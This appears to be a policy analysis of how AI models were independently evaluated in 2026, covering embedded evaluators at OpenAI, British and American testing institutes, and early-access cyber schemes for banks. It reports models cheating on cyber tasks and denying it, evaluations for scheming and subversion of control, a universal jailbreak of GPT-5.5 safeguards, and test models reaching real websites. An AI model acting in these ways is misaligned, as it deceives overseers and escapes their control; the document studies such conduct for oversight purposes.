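Support for placing evaluators inside AI companies grew quickly after the details of the Hugging Face break-in became public. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to take in independent evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same, as Mowshowitz recounts. Altman's phrase was "employee-like access". Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also posted in support of the idea.

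On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum responded with its open letter, which more than 100 people signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories welcomed the companies' calls and set five minimum conditions:

- Companies should use independent evaluators who keep full editorial control. A company should not own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.
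- Each company should take in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies may ask for redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in areas such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
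- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them, and evaluators need funding that would survive such a conclusion.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including systems, data, offices and private conversations with staff. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

Together these conditions would give evaluators roughly the independence of a financial auditor and the access of an employee. The condition on retaliation is probably the hardest to meet, because a company can punish an evaluator by not inviting it back. The signatories mention funding and protection from lawsuits, but neither would force a company to renew an agreement.

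OpenAI published its own principles four days later. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts, wrote them. They name four areas for assessment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One is the company's safety cases, from training to public release. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the conditions in a safety case, and whether training rewards deception or getting round restrictions. Another is the safeguards. Assessors would attack these with grey-box access to see whether they withstand jailbreaks and stop the model giving serious help with biological or cyber attacks.

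OpenAI's principles give assessors less freedom to publish than the letter does. Under the principles, companies would get time to fix a problem before an assessor disclosed it, and could request redactions. Delaying disclosure until a problem is fixed is normal in software security, where early disclosure helps attackers. A delay is harder to justify when the finding is that a company ignored its own rules, because that gives attackers nothing to exploit.

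### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilot agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It presented them as part of its commitments under a White House accord and, according to Mowshowitz, did not mention Altman's pledge. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the people responsible.

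METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can choose its priorities and experiments, but only within that run. METR had recently stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the two have preliminarily agreed on another stress test.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will use its own software to help monitor and debug training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but helping a company debug its training is different from judging its claims for the public. According to The Information, OpenAI also considered buying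 Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

Apollo Research and Transluce have published more of their terms. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the further terms that Mowshowitz and NPR report, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
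| Main question | Do models try to subvert the means of aligning and controlling them, and would anyone notice? | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? |
| Material | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |
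| People | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with an employee who approaches it without pre-approval | OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part |
| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| May not publish | Information from talks with employees, unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | Results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
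| May publish | How redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions |

Transluce takes no fee for the pilot. OpenAI pays for the computing power and provides devices and a workspace. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

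### What the publication terms allow

These terms are better for the public than OpenAI's earlier ones. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The contracts gave OpenAI approval over publications and made the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms confidential, so by default a tester could not tell readers what it had agreed to. Apollo and Transluce can now explain their conditions publicly, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency" and considers an essential part of the pilot.

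An evaluator with this right can report that OpenAI withheld something important, which gives the company a reason not to withhold too much. But if the evaluator writes that redactions seriously weakened its conclusions, readers still can't tell whether the missing pages described a serious failure or only a trade secret, such as a new training method.

The restriction on what Transluce can publish about internal models may matter more than any redaction. If Transluce found that an internal research model behaved like the one behind most of the July break-in, it could tell OpenAI and the board's committee but not the public. There is a reasonable case for some delay, since results about an unreleased model could reveal the company's plans to competitors. A ban with no end date is harder to defend, because the company might never release the model.

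Apollo needs confirmation before it can publish what an OpenAI employee says. If an engineer mentions that the team switched off a monitor for a week because it slowed down training, Apollo has to find a record of the change or ask OpenAI to formally state that the remark is true. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from errors and careless remarks, and financial auditors also ask companies to confirm important statements in writing. But the engineer may be less willing to speak if the company will hear about it.

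### Critics and OpenAI's reply

Safety researchers objected soon after the announcement. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing.

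OpenAI fired three safety employees that autumn, including Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in. All three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise. Korbak thought that embedded auditing only works if auditors really have employee-level access, and that Altman's pledge was "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

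OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and get official statements about things they learn informally. Ahmad said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

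OpenAI has a point about standards, although the open letter had proposed some standards two months earlier. Starting with a pilot also makes sense, because an outsider with unrestricted access to the company's messages would see a lot of personal and commercial information unrelated to safety. But the access is still not employee-like. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to that standard, and it intends to do a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, had signed the open letter in September, so Transluce presumably accepted the pilot as the best terms available.

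Mowshowitz seems about right that the pilots are welcome, because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. Anthropic has not obviously done better on its own, since its redactions to METR's November assessment went further than the letter's signatories would probably accept.

### Access is not evidence

These programmes should be judged on more than the access they give evaluators, because a staff pass, a desk and a Slack account do not show that anything is safe. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo wants evaluators to start from the developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify each one.

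Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests find no tendency towards it, that models never attempted it during internal use, and that someone would notice if a model reasoned about it.

Random sampling can show that attempts at subversion were rare in a company's internal use of a model, but not that there were none. Suppose the company has records of 10 million staff sessions with the model, and an evaluator checks a random 10,000 of them and finds no attempts. By the rule of thumb for zero failures, the upper bound on the rate at 95% confidence is about 3 in 10,000, so there could still be about 3,000 attempts among the 10 million sessions. If the evaluator's method catches only half of all attempts, that figure rises to about 6,000.

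To support "never", the company would have to monitor every session, and the evaluator would have to know how often the monitoring misses something. The claim about internal use therefore depends heavily on the claim about detection. An evaluator can estimate the miss rate by planting known examples of subversion in the records, but a capable model might hide its attempts better than the people who wrote the examples hid theirs. Reading more transcripts or sitting closer to the engineers doesn't solve this problem.

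Too little access can still make a claim impossible to confirm. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If Apollo can examine only that part, it could disprove the claim that training did not reward subversion by finding such a reward there. But it could not confirm the claim, because another part of training might have rewarded subversion.

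## Government institutes that test models before release

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests frontier models before release. They can draw on classified information and colleagues in the security agencies, which private evaluators mostly can't. But they need the companies' consent to test models, much as METR and Apollo Research do. Neither can require a company to submit a model or stop it from releasing one.

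### The two institutes

Britain's institute, AISI, has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. In July 2026 it reported that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026).

The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported. By mid-October the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though many people still call it CAISI. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology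 (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and is the AI industry's main government contact for testing and joint research.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each CAISI employee cost $300,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for about 33 people and leave nothing for computing.

Partnerships may help CAISI do more with its money. In October the data company Scale published DualChem, a set of test questions meant to help agencies judge the risks a model poses in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

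CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, then changed its mind while he was still being onboarded. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, took the job and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director, and other staff have left too. Governments can rarely match what frontier companies pay, so they have to attract people with the work, such as early access to unreleased models and a chance to influence policy. Recruiting this way is probably harder when leadership keeps changing.

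In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is unusual for a company whose models it tests.

| Late 2026 | AISI | CAISI |
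|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Access to unreleased models | If the company consents | If the company consents; agreements with five developers |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |
| Reports on named models | Publishes them | Had stopped publishing them by August |

### CAISI's agreements with developers

On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do research with the companies. CAISI had announced similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and MeriTalk reported that CAISI had since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

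CAISI now has agreements with five developers instead of two. The agreements provide for testing in classified environments, and officials drafted them to be flexible because AI is changing quickly. The announcement doesn't list which terms of the older agreements changed.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on highly capable unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the evaluations and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

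### What a government tester has that a private one lacks

Classified knowledge matters most where the correct answer is secret. If a model proposes a solution to a problem in nuclear weapons design, only someone with a security clearance may know whether it would work, and that person could not safely write the test question for a private evaluator. Government testers can also compare a model's abilities with what intelligence agencies know about real attackers.

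Working with security agencies helps institutes turn test results into practical advice. AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on protecting their computers. When AISI found that a new model could break into weakly protected networks, it directed organisations to the NCSC's basic security scheme in the same report.

Being part of a government can also help an institute get access to models. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations in April 2026, AISI was the only non-American organisation on the list, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Central banks and intelligence agencies elsewhere worried that they were at a disadvantage.

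The drawback is that outsiders can't check a classified test. CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. No company has to meet a standard based on CAISI's tests.

### Claude Mythos Preview

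The AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview shows what a government institute can add when it does publish its results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, called "capture the flag", a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

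These challenges test skills one at a time, whereas a real attack may require dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

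Mythos Preview failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. But it got stuck in the range's ordinary office-computing parts, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

If the model's true success rate were the 3 in 10 seen in testing, an attacker who could make five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. But AISI's ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert someone who would stop the rest. AISI limited its conclusions to what the evidence supported. It concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, and that it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

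The model was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so the results probably understate its ability. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, because undefended ranges will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

By mid-May, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had surpassed the April results, finishing "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence of improvement by itself, since two equally capable checkpoints would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The successes on "Cooling Tower" are more convincing because no model had finished it before.

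### The dispute over GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI found GPT-5.5 the most capable model so far on individual cyber tasks, and it could also complete the 32-step attack. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public, but OpenAI made a version of GPT-5.5 generally available, relying on safeguards meant to make the model refuse dangerous cyber requests from everyone except people it had vetted.

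AISI tested those safeguards too. After six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on harmful requests in general rather than just one. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its external red-teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. But AISI could not test the final version properly, so it could not confirm that the fix worked.

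Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. It accepted that the new safeguards might work, and that OpenAI could also catch misuse by monitoring requests and banning accounts. But it objected that a private company was "grading its own homework" on a matter of national security.

The criticism is fair. OpenAI's statement covers the jailbreaks that testers had already found, and AISI's experts had needed only six hours to find a new one. If the same team had spent 60 hours on the final version without breaking it, OpenAI could reasonably have claimed that its safeguards were much stronger, and if they had broken it again in an afternoon, OpenAI would have had a good reason to delay the release.

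### Who has influence over releases

The White House has more influence over frontier models than either institute, though much of it is informal. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use the newest models, a choice the companies had previously made. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) also reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases.

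The administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders so could not tell what test result, if any, would lead officials to ask a company to hold a model back. Three months later, Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

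In September the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI before an American review. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quoted a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

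The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, that the administration had dropped the request by 11 October. For about two weeks, British testers' access to the most capable American models before release had depended on officials in Washington. AISI is better funded than CAISI and publishes more, but the companies whose models it most needs to test are under the US government's influence.

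CAISI's independence is also in question. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Cyber Director. A White House official said the change was needed because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

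Some critics fear that the White House could alter or play down CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right. The simplest way for CAISI to show that nobody is changing its conclusions would be to publish its reports again, although it would have to leave out classified details.

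### Whether testing is enough without power

Critics of the current system argue that governments have very little say over dangerous models, despite learning a great deal about them. CAISI's 40 evaluations gave officials an early view of upcoming models, but the companies could ignore the results. Casper's team found that outside evaluations have also hardly ever led to binding government action.

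Supporters of voluntary testing reply that it leads companies to cooperate and fix problems. NIST says that its agreements drive "voluntary product improvements". AISI, for example, found a serious weakness in GPT-5.5, and OpenAI changed its safeguards without being ordered to. A company might be less willing to hand over an early checkpoint, or a model without safeguards, if the tester could use what it found to block a launch.

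That risk is real, but drug companies give detailed trial data to regulators who can reject their products, because the law requires it. Voluntary cooperation also tends to fail when it matters most. It led to a repair of GPT-5.5, but no one independently checked the repair, and AISI could not insist when Anthropic declined to submit a model.

A government may not need the power to block releases to fix these problems. It could require companies to let its institute test the final version of a model and publish a summary before launch. The company would still decide whether to release the model, but it would have to justify releasing one that had just failed a test. The institute would need enough skilled staff to finish the tests on time, and CAISI probably could not do this for five developers on $10 million a year.

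## Early access for banks and other operators of critical infrastructure

Some developers now give their most capable models to banks, utilities and software maintainers before a public release, or instead of one. These trusted partners use the models to find and repair flaws in their own systems, not to evaluate the models. Even a bank that finds 200 flaws learns very little about whether the model is safe to release.

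OpenAI gave companies GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to use in defending themselves. It separately gave the model to CAISI and AISI so that they could test its hacking ability and safeguards.

### Why defenders go first

A model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. If both get it on the same day, the attacker will often finish first. An attacker may need only one usable flaw, while a defender has to find the flaw, confirm it, write a patch and install it on every affected machine.

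Many of the flaws are old. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It also found a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The maintainers have fixed both. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) predicted that within 24 months AI models would find vast numbers of such bugs and turn them into working attacks.

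Early access helps defenders only if they use it to fix the vulnerabilities they find. A bank that spends three months collecting findings and patches none of them is no safer, and it now has a list of unpatched vulnerabilities that would be useful to an attacker.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave its Mythos Preview model to eleven named partners, including Microsoft, Apple, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available, because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous uses.

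By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, many in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, which would end the head start between December 2026 and June 2027. That estimate may have been optimistic, since GPT-5.5 could already complete AISI's 32-step attack too.

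Anthropic has since found ways to share the benefits of Mythos without giving customers direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users instruct the model directly. Business customers can now use Claude Security to have Mythos scan their code and return a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they can't ask it to write an attack.

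Organisations that need direct access apply to a vetting scheme, which Anthropic divided into three tiers on 6 October. The table summarises the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Each tier adds to the security controls of the one before.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as transfers between banks |
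| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are running late | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced weekly | Phishing-resistant login, background checks, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic | Single sign-on, managed devices with malware protection |

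Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most operators of critical infrastructure, and running a bank or a power grid doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for the top tier. But existing Glasswing members move to that tier without a new review for current models, according to an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). An organisation that Anthropic chose in April may therefore have broader access than a similar one that applies today.

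### Trusted Access for Cyber

Organisations apply to join OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. An applicant has to identify itself, name a contact, explain how it plans to use the model and sign extra terms, which become part of its contract with OpenAI. U.S. Bank is among the participants.

Approved users get fewer refusals in legitimate security work, but OpenAI still forbids them to steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests. The company also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

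The two companies' schemes have become more alike. Anthropic started with a short list of partners and later opened applications, and both companies now vet customers and relax safeguards for those they approve. Neither can verify everything an approved user does with an answer, so both depend partly on the user's own security. A stolen login to one of these accounts would be more useful to an attacker than a login to an ordinary account.

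### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. It created a voluntary route for the most capable hacking models, with banks and utilities near the front of the queue. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A model would go through these steps:

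1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model meets the threshold. If it does, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the federal government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
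4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model generally, if it wants to.

The 30 days in step 3 come before the trusted partners get the model, though people often describe them as a review before public release. Suppose the government receives a model on 1 March and uses its full 30 days. The partners could then start on 31 March, and if they had 60 days, the public would get the model on 30 May. The order sets no length for the partners' head start, so a bank can't plan its repairs around a fixed period. It also sets no test that the model must pass before general release.

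The order covers more than new models. Within 30 days, CISA had to issue instructions on protecting civilian government systems and help others, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches. This could save a lot of wasted work, because if 50 banks scan the same open-source library separately, its volunteer maintainers may receive 50 reports of one bug.

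Other provisions cover military and national security systems, possible grants for AI tools that detect flaws, recruitment of security specialists, and prosecution of people who use AI to break into computers. Section 3 states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model and relied on existing funds. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The scheme is voluntary, so it could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part. Collecting details of models and threats in federal systems would also make those systems a more attractive target.

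### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework behind steps 3 and 4. Officials met companies about it at the White House on 4 August, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration would share it only with participants. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read.

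Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports their description of it. They said it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Under the framework, developers should submit a model when it is almost ready to launch. Officials from several agencies review it in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's own staff may face limits on using it during the review.

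Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be exempt, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. The exemption leaves defenders without an official head start on models that nobody can withdraw after release. It has some logic, because a developer can't limit a model to trusted partners once its weights are public, but the developer could hold the weights back for 30 days first.

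More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Democrats in Washington were still asking in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). It remained unpublished on 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed basic unanswered questions, such as which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A bank that wants to become a trusted partner therefore has no public criteria to meet.

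### The work inside a bank

When a bank gets early access, its security department does most of the work, with help from software developers, operations staff, lawyers and compliance officers. The details vary between banks, but the access terms and ordinary security practice largely determine the order of the tasks.

The bank's team that manages staff logins decides who may use the model, and human resources arranges background checks where the access tier requires them. Anthropic advises giving Defense Access to most of the security team and to developers who do security work, Red Team Access to the bank's own penetration testers, and Specialized Access only to the few people whose work Red Team Access still blocks. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts as a user. If a bank with Red Team Access goes over 75 users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within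 the limit.

Security engineers isolate the model in a separate workspace and restrict what it can reach. They would normally give it a copy of the code in a test environment, away from live payments. In accidents at Irregular and AISI, models being tested reached real websites, which shows why engineers should check the restrictions themselves.

Lawyers and the staff who manage supplier risk have to consider where the data goes. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. A bank's data could include source code and descriptions of flaws the bank hasn't repaired. Some customers are exempt, and Anthropic is working on a system that would keep the data in the customer's own cloud.

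A bank's application security staff and the managers responsible for each system decide which systems to scan first. Systems that face the internet, move money or contain old code that few employees understand are sensible places to start. The bank must also check what it is allowed to scan. Anthropic's standard approval covers an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, so a bank that runs a supplier's software may have to ask the supplier to scan it.

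Security staff try to reproduce each flaw the model reports safely, because the model can be wrong, and then rank the real ones. Claude Security attaches ratings for confidence and severity, but those ratings may not reflect that a supposedly minor flaw is in the system that approves large transfers, or that another control already makes a severe-looking one unreachable. People who know the bank therefore have to judge how serious each flaw is.

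To patch a flaw, the developers who own the system write a repair, or review one the model suggests, and test that it doesn't break anything. Operations staff then install it, often in a short overnight window. Anthropic requires a person to approve every patch from Claude Security. A bank would want that anyway, since a bad patch can stop payments just as an attack can.

If a bank finds a flaw in someone else's software, it tells the supplier or maintainer privately and waits for a repair before discussing it. Glasswing partners also share lessons with Anthropic and one another as far as they can. Compliance staff deal with regulators, usually through routine supervision if nobody has exploited the flaw. If investigators find that someone has, the incident response team takes over and the bank may have to notify its regulator quickly.

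Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, or roughly 200 each. As a rough illustration, a bank with 200 flaws that each took two days to confirm, repair and test would need 400 days of skilled work. That would take twenty engineers four weeks, assuming the model found no new flaws in the meantime.

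The model costs less than the engineers. Ten million lines of code are very roughly 100 million tokens. In April, Anthropic set a price of $25 per million input tokens for use beyond the free credits. At that price, reading all the code once would cost $2,500 and 50 passes would cost $125,000, not counting the model's output. The engineers would cost $400,000 at $1,000 a day. The gap has since grown, because the latest version, Mythos 5.2, costs $8 per million input tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Free credits help, but a bank without enough engineers will mostly find more problems than it can fix.

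To decide whether to use the same model to answer customers or assess loans, the bank needs model validation, which is separate from this work and which a different team does.

### British banks

British banks were promised access in April 2026. None of the named Glasswing partners was British, and the access available to British banks changed several times over the following months.

The June expansion reached more than 15 countries. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Ten days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered any British bank using them, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the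 company disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models were not affected, so a partner that still had Mythos Preview could presumably have kept using it.

When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. British banks therefore had to wait longer than their American competitors to get the newer model back, for reasons unrelated to their own security.

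Since October, British banks have been able to apply for the same three tiers as American banks. Defense Access, which has a two-day target, would cover most of what a bank needs. To get Specialized Access, which covers the riskiest tests of payment systems, a British bank would have to pass a review that involves the US government. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over its access. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible in the US and abroad.

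### Objections to limited release

In a June announcement, Anthropic said it had about 200 Glasswing partners and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The partners were at most about one in a thousand of these. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that AI companies now help to decide which defenders get the best capabilities. JPMorganChase could probably have afforded good security without the help, whereas a community bank may have a handful of security staff.

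Shared software makes this inequality less severe than it looks. When a Glasswing partner repairs a flaw in Linux, the fix protects every bank that installs it. Small banks also tend to buy their main systems from suppliers, so giving one supplier access may protect hundreds of banks. But shared repairs don't help with code that a bank wrote itself, and once a patch is public, attackers can study it and attack organisations that haven't installed it. Scanning products like Claude Security seem the best way to reach smaller organisations, provided they have staff with time to deal with the results.

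Government influence over who gets access is a more serious problem. When OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, it also told officials which partners were taking part. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, says the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July and calls the result a licensing system without any law behind it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion.

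The ban on licensing in Executive Order 14409 offers little protection here because it limits only what officials may do under one section of the order. In June the government used export controls instead. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving early access to one political party and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it under an unpublished framework.

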